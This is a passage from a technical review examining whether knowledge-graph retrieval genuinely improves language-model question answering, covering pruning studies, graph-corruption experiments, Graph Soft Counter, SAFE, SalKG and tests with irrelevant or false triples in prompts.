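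RoBERTa-large scored about 20 points below people on CommonsenseQA, which left plenty of room for a five-point gain from a graph. A graph can add very little to a model that scores 92%, because that model already agrees with the official answers more often than the annotators do. If a graph raised its score further, the model might be matching the question writers' choices more closely without having learned any more about the world.

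### Where a graph might still help

A graph helps more when the model has never seen the fact it needs. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested this by inventing drugs, diseases and symptoms and putting the facts about them in a graph. Without the graph, the same four models scored 21% to 23% on four-option questions, about what guessing would give. With it, they scored 98.7% to 100%. Both researchers work for the company that makes the study's graph database, but a gap this large doesn't depend on small judgment calls.

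It's less clear that the graph format mattered. In another test with invented facts, giving the model the source text also produced 100% accuracy. The graph did reduce the number of model calls for 80 questions from 80 to 40, because the program could look up a stored fact again without calling the model. Models can also sometimes guess new facts. They identified the use of 13 drugs approved in 2026 about 84% of the time, mostly because drug names follow conventions that hint at what the drug treats.

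Gains on specialist questions fall somewhere in between. In *EpiGraph* (2026), a graph about epilepsy raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 24%, to 82%, on questions about matching drugs to patients' genes. Two open models gained more, with 42% for Qwen and 36% for Llama. *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare LLMs* (2026) reports weaker results. Only one of its medical graphs improved the average score across models, by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. That graph helped two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral, while larger models gained little or got worse.

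Unlike facts about an invented drug, everyday knowledge appears in some form throughout a model's training text. A graph is more likely to help with commonsense questions about particular people and places, because they combine a general rule with facts that may be obscure. CommonWhy contains 15,000 of these questions, all starting with "why". One is why Katarina Barley, a German politician, wouldn't need a visa to travel to the UK. Acceptable answers include German citizenship, diplomatic status and British citizenship.

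Toroghi and colleagues built the questions so that Wikidata contains every fact they need. GPT-5.1 proposed general rules, such as one linking citizenship to visas, and two people checked them. A program then searched Wikidata for real people, places and events that fit each rule, and two annotators searched the related facts for other valid explanations. Half the questions are about well-documented entities and half are about obscure ones, and both halves use the same rules. GPT-4o judged whether each response matched one of the accepted answers.

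| System | Obscure entities | Well-known entities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 57.1% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.1 with KGR | 56.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.1 with KB-Binder | 18.5% | 20.5% |

KGR has the model draft an answer and then corrects its claims against the graph. This raised accuracy by 1.8 points on well-known entities but lowered it by 0.9 on obscure ones, where one would expect the graph to help most. KB-Binder translates the question into a database query. This works badly for a question such as why someone doesn't need a visa, because Wikidata has the relevant facts but no single entry with the answer, so the model still has to supply the rule that connects them.

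These scores leave room for improvement, unlike those on CommonsenseQA. But o3 and GPT-5.1 date from 2025, and stronger models have come out since. The scoring may also be too strict, because a valid explanation that the annotators missed would count as wrong. Neither KGR nor KB-Binder gives the model retrieved paths the way KagNet or KnowGPT does, so the CommonWhy results don't yet cover that approach.

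Small models are the other plausible case, but there the graph's benefit has to be compared with that of simply using a slightly larger model. Usmanova, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured both accuracy and energy use in *Reporting and Analysing the Environmental Impact of Language Models*. They turned triples from ConceptNet and ATOMIC, a graph of everyday events and their causes and effects, into about 1.2 million training sentences. They trained two sizes of T5 on these sentences, then fine-tuned both models to answer "why" questions about short stories. BLEU measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, and higher scores are better.

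| Model | BLEU | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small (60 million parameters) | 21.93 | 1.52 kWh |
| T5-small with graph sentences | 22.94 | 5.19 kWh |
| T5-base (220 million parameters) | 24.43 | 2.74 kWh |
| T5-base with graph sentences | 24.57 | 13.42 kWh |

Adding the graph's facts to training raised T5-small's accuracy by one point and T5-base's by almost nothing, while training used 3.4 and 4.9 times as much energy, respectively. T5-base without the graph did better than T5-small with it and used about half the energy. This method doesn't retrieve paths for each question, so these energy figures don't apply directly to systems such as QA-GNN, which took about 20 hours to train on two graphics cards.

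Retrieval also takes time and storage. VisKG-LM encodes its path images as vectors in advance to save work later, which took about three hours and 21 GiB of storage for CommonsenseQA. On medical questions, its model then ran faster than GreaseLM's, but with the time to load the stored vectors, the whole process took 24.9 milliseconds per batch of questions, compared with 16.0 for GreaseLM.

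## Whether models use what the paths say

QA-GNN beats RoBERTa-large by more than chance would explain, but the size of the gain doesn't reveal its cause. A graph can raise accuracy in three ways:

- through the content of a path, such as the facts that adults work and that people use offices for work
- through the pattern of typed links, such as how many AtLocation or Causes links join the question to an option, whichever concepts they join
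- through a side effect of training with an extra module, which can change how the language model learns even if the graph holds nothing useful.

Models reason over paths only if they use the paths' content. Researchers have tested whether they do by simplifying the graph encoder until it can no longer represent that content, and by corrupting the graph to see whether accuracy falls.

### Pruning the graph encoders

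*GNN is a Counter?* starts by pruning KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN. Pruning deletes some of a network's weights, the learned numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. If a network stays as accurate without a part, it does not need that part.

The pruning method, sparse variational dropout, adds noise to every weight during training, making each one a random number with mean θ and variance αθ². Training adjusts both θ and α. The training objective favours a large α, so noise grows on every weight unless it causes wrong answers. An α of *p*/(1 − *p*) corresponds to dropping the weight with probability *p*, so an α of 1 means dropping it half the time and an α of 19 means dropping it 95% of the time. The method then sets the noisiest weights to zero.

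Pruning did not lower accuracy. On the in-house test questions of CommonsenseQA, accuracy went from 69.01% to 70.48% for KagNet, from 71.11% to 72.66% for MHGRN and from 73.41% to 73.57% for QA-GNN.

In all three systems, the layer that takes in the concepts' starting vectors kept almost none of its weights. Those vectors are the main way a concept's meaning enters the graph encoder, so without them an encoder can distinguish *office* from *classroom* only if the links around them differ. In QA-GNN, the layer that encodes relations and concept types kept a large share of its weights, while the layers that compute attention kept few.

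This result can hold even though GreaseLM's accuracy fell to 60.8% when it started from random concept vectors, because deleting an input is different from filling it with noise. Pruning also happens during training, so it shows that these systems can learn to do without concept vectors, not that the original versions ignored them.

### Graph Soft Counter

The pruning results led the same researchers to a much smaller network, Graph Soft Counter (GSC), which stores a single number for each concept and each link. Like QA-GNN, it adds a context node for the question and links it to the matched concepts. The program works as follows:

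1. Give every link a value between 0 and 1. A small network computes it from three labels: the relation and the types of the two nodes that the link joins.
2. Set every node's total to zero.
3. Add to each link's value the total of the node it comes from.
4. Set each node's total to the sum of the values on the links that arrive at it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 once.
6. Take the context node's total as the graph score.
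7. Have RoBERTa-large read the question and option, and turn its vector into a text score with one small layer.
8. Add the two scores.

Within the graph, only step 1 involves learned numbers. Four node types and 38 relations give at most 4 × 38 × 4 = 608 combinations of labels, so training in effect fills in a table of 608 values.

Take the option "office", and suppose the graph contains only *glue stick*, *office* and the context node. Each link runs in both directions, and all the values here are invented:

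| From | To | Value |
|---|---|---|
| glue stick | context | 0.5 |
| office | context | 0.4 |
| context | glue stick | 0.3 |
| context | office | 0.3 |
| glue stick | office (AtLocation) | 0.1 |
| office | glue stick (AtLocation, reversed) | 0.2 |

In the first round, *glue stick* receives 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 and *office* receives 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. In the second round, the link from *glue stick* to the context node carries 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, and the one from *office* carries 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The graph score is 1.8.

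Without the AtLocation link, both concepts would total 0.3 after the first round, and the graph score would be 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. The link therefore adds 0.3, the sum of its two values. Every other link between matched concepts works the same way, so the graph score is a weighted count of links.

"Classroom" also gets 1.8, because its link to *glue stick* has the same labels. Since every value is positive, every link raises an option's score, even an Antonym link. An option with more matched concepts also gets a higher score. If the matcher finds *desk drawer*, *desk* and *drawer* for the third option, and only *desk drawer* links to *glue stick*, the invented values give that option 3.2.

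### What the counts achieve

This weighted count did at least as well as the networks it replaced. The table leaves out the language model's own parameters.

| Added to RoBERTa-large | Parameters | CommonsenseQA (in-house test) | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 68.69% | 64.80% |
| MHGRN | 547,000 | 71.11% | 66.85% |
| QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 73.41% | 67.80% |
| GSC | 3,000 | 74.48% | 70.33% |

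Training took about two hours on one graphics card, while the other methods often took more than ten.

GSC's lead over QA-GNN on CommonsenseQA is 1.1 points, or about 13 questions, which could be due to chance. Two runs of GSC itself were both right on only 69% of the questions, and exactly one was right on about 11%. With that much disagreement between runs, a gap needs to be about 1.8 points to rule out chance. The OpenBookQA lead depends on a correction to QA-GNN's score. QA-GNN's paper reported 70.53%, but that figure came from picking the version of each run that did best on the test questions. Picking by development score, as the other systems did, gives 67.80%.

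The researchers also tried simply counting how often each combination of concept type, relation and concept type occurred in the subgraph, and giving the counts to a two-layer network. This reached 73.62% accuracy with one-hop features and 74.13% with two-hop features, so the second hop added about six correct answers.

Like CORN, GSC did best on this dataset without intermediate concepts such as *work*, when the graph held only concepts named in the question and the option. When allowed up to 32, 64, 128 or 256 concepts, it scored 74.40%, 73.93%, 72.78% and 73.89%.

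So a system can match the path encoders' accuracy on this dataset without multi-hop paths. The graph can still be useful, because link types are information too. If a question asks for a kind of geological feature and the graph has an IsA link from an option to *geological feature*, that link is good evidence for the option, and GSC can count it. GSC also gained 5.5 points over RoBERTa-large on OpenBookQA, where a system can't simply discard the one human-written option.

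But GSC can't weight link types according to the question. It combines text and graph only by adding their scores at the end, so a Causes link counts the same in a "where" question as in a "why" question.

The paper presents GSC as easy to interpret because readers can see the value of each kind of link. But its list of the 30 highest learned values is easy to misread. Twenty of them, including the top nine, belong to links between two question concepts, such as a reversed Desires link at 0.96. If the matcher finds the same question concepts for every option, these links add the same amount to every score and can't change the answer. The highest value for a link between the question and an option is 0.31, for IsA. AtLocation links between the question and an option are not on the list, so their value is below 0.04, although almost half the questions came from AtLocation triples. This makes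 sense because most of the wrong options for those questions have the same link.

### Corrupting the graph after training

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, kept the networks as they were and changed the graph. They trained a relation network and MHGRN on the normal ConceptNet, with BERT-base reading the text, and then froze both models. Before testing, they corrupted the whole graph in one of five ways:

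1. Relation swapping picks two links at random and exchanges their relations.
2. Relation replacement gives a link the relation that a separate model, trained to judge ConceptNet triples, rates least likely for its two concepts.
3. Link rewiring keeps the first concept and the relation but points the link at a concept that is not a neighbour.
4. Link deletion removes all but ten links from the entire graph.
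5. Learned replacement also changes relations, but a program trained by trial and error chooses them. At each step it starts from a random concept, picks one of its links, and picks a new relation from a short list of the least plausible ones. Its reward rises as the frozen model's probabilities get closer to the right answers.

Three controls gave the model no useful information from the graph. One replaced the graph vector with zeros, another with random numbers, and the third replaced the vectors of all concepts and relations with random numbers.

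| Graph | CommonsenseQA, relation network | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, relation network | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 53.41% | 53.41% | 62.00% | 62.00% |
| Original | 56.87% | 57.21% | 66.80% | 68.00% |
| Relations swapped | 53.42% | 53.42% | 67.00% | 67.30% |
| Relations replaced | 53.42% | 52.22% | 66.80% | 67.60% |
| Links rewired | 53.42% | 52.22% | 66.60% | 67.00% |
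| Links deleted | 52.21% | 51.00% | 66.80% | 67.60% |
| Learned replacement | 55.21% | 55.52% | 67.30% | 67.70% |
| Zero graph vector | 53.10% | 53.99% | 64.80% | 66.40% |
| Random graph vector | 52.60% | 52.48% | 64.75% | 65.90% |
| Random concept and relation vectors | 53.02% | 54.03% | 64.45% | 64.85% |

On CommonsenseQA, the four simple corruption methods erased the whole gain from the graph, which for MHGRN was 3.8 points, or about 47 questions. The loss was gradual, and MHGRN fell to the level of the model without a graph when 60% of the relations were replaced or all of them were swapped. Four of the eight accuracies for simple corruption are exactly 53.42%, a strange coincidence for averages over three runs of two different models.

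Swapping the relation labels leaves every link in place, so a model that only checked whether an option had any link to the question would have kept its gain. Both models must therefore have depended on the labels, but they may not have understood them. A model learns a response to each label during training, and labels in unexpected places will disturb it whether or not that response reflects the label's meaning. Retraining on the corrupted graph would show whether the true labels are necessary, but Raman and colleagues kept the models frozen.

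The result on OpenBookQA was the opposite. With ten links left in the graph, MHGRN scored 67.6%, two questions out of 500 below its score with the full graph. It still beat the model without a graph by 5.6 points, so nearly all of the gain came from something other than ConceptNet's links.

The zero-vector control suggests that adding a module may itself raise accuracy. With no information from the graph, MHGRN still beat the model without a graph by 4.4 points (22 questions), and the relation network beat that model by 2.8 points (14 questions). Possible causes include a change in how the text encoder learned during joint training, or less tuning of the baseline. The concept vectors also seem to help. A graph with almost no links still gives MHGRN a vector for each matched concept, and replacing the concept and relation vectors with random ones lowered its accuracy to 64.85%.

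Learned replacement kept about half the gain on CommonsenseQA, though it made the triples as implausible as simple replacement did. The judging model's average score for the graph's triples fell from 0.94 to 0.31. The program learned from the right answers, so it could choose labels that pushed the model towards them. The result shows that a label's effect on these models need not match its meaning to people. It is poor evidence that the models ignore labels, because a program can't steer a model with labels that have no effect.

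The results differed again when Raman and colleagues ran the same tests on systems that recommend films and music. On film data, a system called RippleNet scored 91.30 without a graph and 97.46 with one, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Replacing every relation label left the score at 97.45, while deleting the links lowered it to 90.22, so the gain from the graph depended on the links but not on their labels.

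### The case for typed paths

A defender of path reasoning can accept most of this. A count of typed links summarizes knowledge, and choosing an option with a Causes link to the question over one with a vague RelatedTo link is a simple kind of inference. The corruption results on CommonsenseQA support this view, because the gain vanished when the relations were wrong.

The best evidence for this reply comes from *Great Truths are Always Simple* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), which first examined the text and graph parts of QA-GNN separately. On CommonsenseQA's development questions, the text part alone answered at least 70% correctly, and the graph part alone no more than 60%. Shrinking each concept's vector to a single number did not hurt the graph part's accuracy, but deleting many of the links lowered it considerably.

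They then built SAFE, which uses whole paths but discards the concepts' names. It lists every path of up to two hops from a question concept to an option concept, and replaces each name with "question", "option" or "other". The path from *adult* through *work* to *office* becomes

question → CapableOf → other → UsedFor (reversed) → option

A small network gives each such pattern a value. SAFE multiplies the value by the pattern's frequency in the subgraph, sums the results, rescales the total and adds it to the text score. The graph part has 4,700 parameters, and the system reached 74.03% on CommonsenseQA's in-house test and 69.20% on OpenBookQA.

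SAFE's advantage was largest when training data was scarce:

| Share of CommonsenseQA training data | RoBERTa-large | QA-GNN | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42.84% | 37.77% | 56.51% |
| 20% | 58.47% | 50.15% | 65.16% |
| 50% | 66.13% | 69.33% | 70.72% |
| 100% | 68.69% | 73.41% | 74.03% |

With a tenth of the data, typed paths added 13.7 points, so they must carry information that the language model would otherwise need many examples to learn. At 10% and 20% of the data, QA-GNN did worse than using no graph, so a large extra module can also hurt performance.

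But the low-data advantage depends on the dataset. With a tenth of OpenBookQA's training data, SAFE beat RoBERTa-large by only 1.8 points, or nine questions. This suggests that much of the information in the path patterns is about how the question writers built CommonsenseQA from ConceptNet. With full training data, SAFE beat RoBERTa-large by 0.6, 1.9 and 4.0 points on three other commonsense datasets.

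The limits of what SAFE can represent also weaken the reply. Like GSC, it gives a pattern the same value in every question, so the values could be listed in a table in advance, as Jiang and colleagues point out. Patterns with Causes or CapableOf tend to have high values, and patterns with RelatedTo low ones. If *adult* reached *classroom* through *teach* by the same two relations as it reaches *office* through *work*, SAFE would count the two paths equally. It can prefer an option because its links are specific, but not because of the facts in those links.

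The longer paths also added little. SAFE's score is only 0.4 points above the plain count of one-hop links, or about five questions.

The reply is hardest to defend on OpenBookQA. Raman and colleagues' models kept their gain there with almost no links, and SAFE's gain varied widely with the language model. SAFE raised AristoRoBERTa from 78.40% to 87.13%, but BERT-large only from 59.00% to 59.20%, a difference of one question. If the gain came from facts in the graph, one would expect the weaker model to benefit more. MHGRN lowered BERT-large's accuracy on the same questions to 46.20%.

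The reply is therefore partly correct for CommonsenseQA, because the systems use relation labels and those labels carry information about the answer. But neither study shows a system combining the facts along a path.

### Random facts in fine-tuned models

Raman and colleagues changed the graph only after training. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, changed the knowledge in both training and testing, which tests whether a model needs the right facts. They used five systems that add facts to models such as BERT. For example, ERNIE adds a vector for each person, place or thing that a sentence mentions, and K-BERT inserts whole triples into the text.

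For each system, Fu and colleagues compared facts that match the text with facts drawn at random from the same source and, in some tests, with random noise. They ran each test five times. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds.

| System and task | Plain BERT | Matching facts | Random facts | Noise |
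|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, classifying what a phrase refers to | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| K-BERT, finding medical terms | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| LUKE, answering questions about a passage | 90.9 | 92.34 | 92.39 | 92.33 |

Models given random facts generally scored within one point of those given matching facts across 12 datasets, and noise was barely worse. Plain BERT is not a matched baseline for ERNIE or LUKE, because both also had extra training before fine-tuning, which could explain their whole advantage over it.

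Fu and colleagues suspect that the sources are too large and messy for a model to learn from during fine-tuning, so the facts act as noise. Noise can still help a little, as training on slightly altered copies of the data does.

They tested this idea by giving BERT-base much simpler facts. For a sentence about the famous cat Grumpy Cat, they added only "Grumpy Cat cat animal". The general categories came from WordNet, which has about 117,000 concepts, compared with more than 80 million entries in Wikidata. On FewRel, a test of recognising how two things in a sentence relate, BERT-base scored 84.89 alone, 87.34 with matching categories and 83.43 with random ones. This time the content mattered, and random categories lowered the score. On the task used to test ERNIE, the gap between matching and random categories was still only 0.4 points.

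None of these tasks is commonsense question answering, and the models are small and date from 2018 to 2020. Fu and colleagues also tried ChatGPT on a sample of relation questions. It scored 88% without added facts, 88% with Wikidata triples and 92% with the simple categories, but they did not test it with random facts.

Liu and colleagues tested larger models with random sentences as a control, and the results depended on the dataset. On CommonsenseQA, relevant statements helped the fine-tuned model UnifiedQA no more than random sentences did. On the QASC science questions, the same model scored 81.75% alone, 82.18% with random sentences, 84.02% with statements written by GPT-3 and 90.06% with the facts the question writers had recorded. So a fine-tuned model can use facts well when they are the ones the question needs.

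Training a model specifically to read facts can make it depend heavily on them. *LM-CORE* (2022) describes a system that receives triples along with a factual query. Its first choice was right for 41.69% of queries with relevant triples, but only 19.51% with random ones, about as well as RoBERTa-base did with no triples (20.46%). Relevant triples also helped RoBERTa-base without the special training, raising its score to 30.06%.

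### Large language models with the wrong graph

A large language model that receives triples in its prompt gets no extra module or retraining, so any change in its answers must come from the prompt. Canedo used this setup to test how the content of the triples affects answers to 125 questions about facts in Wikidata. The six models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Each prompt held 50 triples, made up of the chain that leads to the answer and other true facts about nearby entities. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the accepted one.

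In an experiment with four of the models, Canedo kept the chain and replaced all the other triples with ones from an unrelated question. The score barely moved, from 0.579 to 0.583. In another, with all six models, Canedo replaced all the triples with those from a different question, and the score fell to 0.005. These models clearly read the triples, since they could pick out the relevant chain when about half the triples in the prompt were irrelevant.

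The near-zero score is partly due to the instructions, which told the models to answer only from the provided facts. When the instructions also let the models use their own knowledge, they scored 0.627 with the right graph and 0.231 with the wrong one. Almost all of the score with the wrong graph came from questions the models could answer without help, on which they scored 0.551, compared with 0.006 on the rest.

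The instructions also affect the baseline score. With no facts in the prompt, the models scored 0.299 under a free prompt, which let them use knowledge from training, and 0.035 under a strict prompt, which told them to use only the provided facts. Canedo's first analysis compared the strict prompt with a graph to a free prompt without one. It suggested that graphs lower scores on questions that need three or four hops, but Canedo withdrew that finding because the two prompts differed in more than the graph. Using the strict prompt for both favors the graph, because the baseline can't draw on knowledge from training. A fair estimate of what a graph adds requires a free prompt both with and without the graph, and Canedo did not run that comparison with identical wording.

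Sui, He and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, applied Raman and colleagues' four simple corruption methods to graphs given to large models. The questions call for paragraph-long answers, such as explaining the relationship between Alexander the Great and Aristotle. The facts come from DBpedia, with an average of 152 links per question after pruning. They found the graph still reduced false statements when part of it was corrupted. This could mean that the models relied on the links that were still correct, or that they made little use of the relation labels. Canedo's results favour the first explanation, since they suggest that models can ignore bad triples as long as the good ones are there.

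These results only partly apply to commonsense questions, because a CommonsenseQA prompt already lists the answer among the options. A model that has learned that adults use glue sticks in offices can pick the right option without using any paths. One could test whether it uses them by keeping the instructions fixed and swapping the ConceptNet paths for those of another question, ideally on questions that the model gets wrong without paths. None of these large-model studies did this with ConceptNet paths.

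## When a retrieved path misleads the model

A model that relies on retrieved facts can get a question wrong because of them. Retrieval for a commonsense question usually returns a few paths that help, many that make no difference, and some that support a wrong option.

### Four kinds of bad path

A path can be bad in four ways:

- It can be false. When Wang and colleagues trained their path generator without ordinary text, it connected harmony to making peace through *committing perjury*.
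- It can be true but irrelevant. Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *SALKG*, give the question "Where do soldiers not deployed eat their food?" with the option "neighbor's house". ConceptNet links *food* to *house* through something found in houses, which is no evidence about soldiers. The right answer is military base.
- It can be true of the wrong sense of a word. *River bank* is one of the off-topic concepts in the illustration of noisy retrieval by Yasunaga and colleagues. A link from *bank* to *river* is true, but not of the kind of bank that holds money.
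- It can be true and relevant, but cancelled by the question's wording. People use round brushes on hair, but one CommonsenseQA question asks what a round brush is an example of "if it is not used for hair".

Each kind needs a different remedy. Checking the facts catches only the false paths. A relevance score like QA-GNN's can reduce the weight of paths about houses or rivers, but it may still rank *hair* highly for the brush question, because hair is what the question is about. Only a system that accounts for "not" can handle the last kind.

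### Why the graph has no "not"

ConceptNet mostly records what is typical, such as what people use a thing for or where they keep it. A question can assume an atypical situation, which the graph cannot represent. Concept matching also drops "not", so the brush question returns the same subgraph with or without it.

A few of ConceptNet's relations, such as NotCapableOf, are negative, but they too record general facts rather than what a particular question supposes. A missing link between two concepts doesn't help either, because the fact may be false or nobody may have entered it.

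This matters most for systems that add separate scores for the text and the graph, as Graph Soft Counter does. Suppose the graph scores are 1.0 for "hair brush" and 0.4 for "art supply", with or without "not". If the language model handles the negation correctly and scores them 0.6 and 1.0, the totals are 1.6 and 1.4. The system then picks "hair brush", although the language model alone would have been right.

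In KagNet and MHGRN, the text affects the weights on paths, so "not" could in principle lower the weight of a path about hair. QA-GNN also passes messages from the text to the concepts. Yasunaga and colleagues compared these systems on the in-house test questions that contain a word such as "no", "not", "nothing" or "unlikely".

| System | All questions | Questions with negation |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, no graph | 68.7% | 54.2% |
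| KagNet | 69.0% | 54.2% |
| MHGRN | 71.1% | 54.8% |
| QA-GNN without links from the question to the concepts | 71.5% | 55.1% |
| QA-GNN | 73.4% | 58.8% |

MHGRN gains 2.4 points over RoBERTa-large on all questions but only 0.6 on negated ones. QA-GNN gains 4.7 points on all questions and 4.6 on negated ones, so it keeps its advantage when the question has a negation. But RoBERTa-large and QA-GNN both score about 14.5 points lower on negated questions than overall, so QA-GNN does not make them easier relative to the rest. If a tenth of the 1,241 test questions contain a negation, QA-GNN's 4.6-point gain on them is only about six questions.

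Yasunaga and colleagues also changed the wording of individual questions. QA-GNN correctly answered "art supply" to the original brush question and "hair brush" when they removed "not". It also correctly answered "hair brush" when they replaced "hair" with "art", so that the brush was not used for art. RoBERTa answered "hair brush" all three times.

A second set of questions asks what you may become if you have to read a very dry book:

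| Wording | Right answer | RoBERTa | QA-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry book, may become | bored | bored | bored |
| dry book, may not become | interested | bored | interested |
| book that is not dry, may become | interested | bored | interested |
| book that is not dry, may not become | bored | bored | interested |

QA-GNN gets the double negation wrong. RoBERTa gets it right, but only because it always answers "bored". A system that switched its answer whenever the question contained at least one "not" would give the same four answers as QA-GNN, so these examples don't show that QA-GNN works out what each "not" applies to.

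### Learning when to ignore the graph

Most graph systems use the graph for every question. Chan and colleagues designed SalKG to learn, from measurements, when the graph helps and which parts of it matter.

To measure whether the whole graph helps, they train one model with the graph and one without, then compare the probabilities that the two give each option:

- for the right option, usefulness = *p*(with graph) − *p*(without graph)
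- for a wrong option, usefulness = *p*(without graph) − *p*(with graph).

The graph counts as useful for an option if its usefulness score is above 0.01. Suppose that adding the graph raises the probability of the correct answer, "office", from 0.40 to 0.55 and that of a wrong answer, "classroom", from 0.35 to 0.40. The graph's score is 0.15 for "office" and −0.05 for "classroom", so its labels are 1 and 0.

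These labels depend on the right answers, which a system doesn't have at test time. SalKG therefore trains a third network to predict them. If its prediction is *y*, a number between 0 and 1, the final output is

*y* × (output with graph) + (1 − *y*) × (output without graph).

A second version of SalKG scores each concept or path by removing it and measuring how far the probability of the right option falls, or how far that of a wrong option rises. It labels the top 10% as useful, and training pushes the model's attention towards them. A combined version uses the path labels inside the graph model and then sets how much weight that model's output gets.

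Chan and colleagues' measurements show why choosing when to use the graph could help. In one run on CommonsenseQA with BERT and Wang and colleagues' path encoder, the models with and without the graph were both right on 46.0% of the questions. Only the model with the graph was right on 10.6%, and only the model without it on 9.4%. The graph therefore gained about 132 questions and lost about 117, a net gain of 1.2 points. Some of this is ordinary variation between training runs, since two runs of Graph Soft Counter also disagreed on about 11% of questions.

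A system that always chose the right model for each question would have scored 66.1% in that run. SalKG's whole-graph version scored 56.65%, the same as the model that always used the graph, so it is evidently much harder to predict when the graph will help than to measure this afterwards.

Results for RoBERTa-large on the in-house test questions were somewhat better when averaged over more runs. Without a graph, the model scored 69.65% on these questions.

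| Graph encoder | Always uses the graph | SalKG, whole graph | SalKG, paths or concepts | SalKG, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHGRN | 73.14% | 73.64% | 70.00% | 73.37% |
| Path generator | 72.58% | 73.07% | 72.12% | 72.67% |
| Relation network | 71.37% | 73.11% | 71.64% | 74.13% |

The largest gain, 2.76 points or about 34 questions, was for the relation network. The other two encoders gained half a point or less. Chan and colleagues compared the best version of SalKG with the best alternative in 11 settings across CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and a third dataset, CODAH. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in two settings, both with the relation network.

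Teaching the model which parts of the graph matter did not work well by itself. With MHGRN it lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while random labels for the concepts gave 73.09%, almost the same as no labels. Chan and colleagues think this version overfits because it has to attend to particular parts of the graph even when the whole graph is useless. It also takes a lot of computation, because measuring usefulness requires an extra run of the model for each path.

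SalKG's clearest benefit is protection against a bad graph. Chan and colleagues shuffled either the relation labels or the concept labels across the graph and measured accuracy again:

| System, with RoBERTa-large | Normal graph | Relations shuffled | Concepts shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHGRN | 73.14% | 67.41% | 67.35% |
| MHGRN with SalKG, whole graph | 73.64% | 72.53% | 71.83% |
| MHGRN with SalKG, combined | 73.37% | 69.84% | 69.58% |

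With shuffled labels, MHGRN scores more than two points lower than RoBERTa-large alone, so a bad graph can be worse than no graph. The whole-graph version of SalKG loses only one to two points, because it can fall back on the model without a graph. The combined version loses nearly all its gain.

Most of the gain can't come from correct relation labels. With shuffled relations, the whole-graph version is still 2.9 points above the model without a graph, which is almost three quarters of its usual gain. Combining two separately trained models may account for some of that.

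### Irrelevant triples from ConceptNet

A large language model receives the triples as text and has no trained component that sets the weight of the graph, so it has to decide how much to rely on them. *Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports one of the few tests of this with ConceptNet. It used Llama 2-Chat, an open model from 2023, without further training, on the 1,221 development questions of CommonsenseQA. With no triples, the model scored 56.84%.

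| Triples in the prompt | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the question | 58.64% | 57.82% | 57.90% |
| Unrelated to the question | 53.56% | 53.24% | 53.97% |

The unrelated triples lowered accuracy by about three points, or 35 to 44 questions. The similar ones raised it by one to two points, or 12 to 22 questions. This suggests that a weak retriever can hurt this model's accuracy more than a good one helps it. Adding a fourth similar triple lowered accuracy to 56.35%, slightly below the score with no triples.

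The evidence is thin for the paper's more surprising claim, that unrelated triples help if they form a connected path. Nine versions used connected paths that started from an unrelated concept or otherwise had little to do with the question. Only two beat the model without triples, and the better one scored 57.58%, a gain of nine questions. The other seven did worse than the model without triples. Connected paths seemed to do less damage than separate unrelated triples, but the differences are small. This pattern fits the idea that a model can more easily ignore an off-topic passage if it is coherent.

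The triple's position mattered more. With one relevant triple, accuracy was 58.64% when the triple came before the question and 54.55% when it came after. Swapping the order of the two links in a connected path lowered accuracy from 59.13% to 58.07%. Some of these changes may come from how the model phrased its answers, because the scoring counted an answer as wrong if it named two options or paired the right word with the wrong letter.

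*MAGIC-VQA* (2025) reports a similar limit for questions about images. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2-VL received between zero and ten commonsense triples. Accuracy was highest with six and fell with more, which the paper attributes to irrelevant or redundant triples.

### False statements in the prompt

A false fact, unlike an irrelevant one, can contradict the right answer. *ACCORD* (Roewer-Després, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested how models respond to false statements by adding them to CommonsenseQA questions, using templates for six ConceptNet relations, including AtLocation, PartOf and Causes.

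In one question, the model must choose the first place where someone leaving the planet ends up, and the options include "outer space" and "pay debts". The prompt also supplies the premises that paying debts is part of a forest and the forest appears near the planet, while outer space is part of a watch and the watch does not. A model that follows these premises should answer "pay debts".

The questions are deliberately absurd so that a model can't answer them from memory. Roewer-Després and colleagues also control how many statements the model has to combine and how many irrelevant statements are added. They allow only combinations that make sense. For example, if a part is in a thing and the thing is near a place, the part is near that place, but being near a cause doesn't imply being near its effect.

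As the problems grew moderately larger, the accuracy of leading 2024 models fell below that of random guessing, so the models were probably choosing the ordinary answer, or another wrong one, systematically.

A model that relies on what it learned in training is harder to mislead with a false triple about everyday life, but it may also fail to use a correct path when its own belief is wrong. ACCORD's instructions require models to treat false statements as true, so a low score there is a failure to follow instructions, although ignoring such statements would be the right response in ordinary question answering.

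### Wrong triples in factual questions

The largest study of bad triples in prompts used factual questions and facts from Wikidata. Canedo reported it in September 2026, with 16 experiments and 30,841 trials on six models. As the earlier comparison showed, the models lost the benefit of the graph without the chain of triples leading to the answer, but replacing all the other triples barely changed the score.

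Replacing only 25% or 50% of the other triples made as little difference. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of replacing all of them runs from −0.019 to +0.031. The result was much the same on the 48 questions the models could not answer without a graph, so prior knowledge of the answers doesn't explain the small effect.

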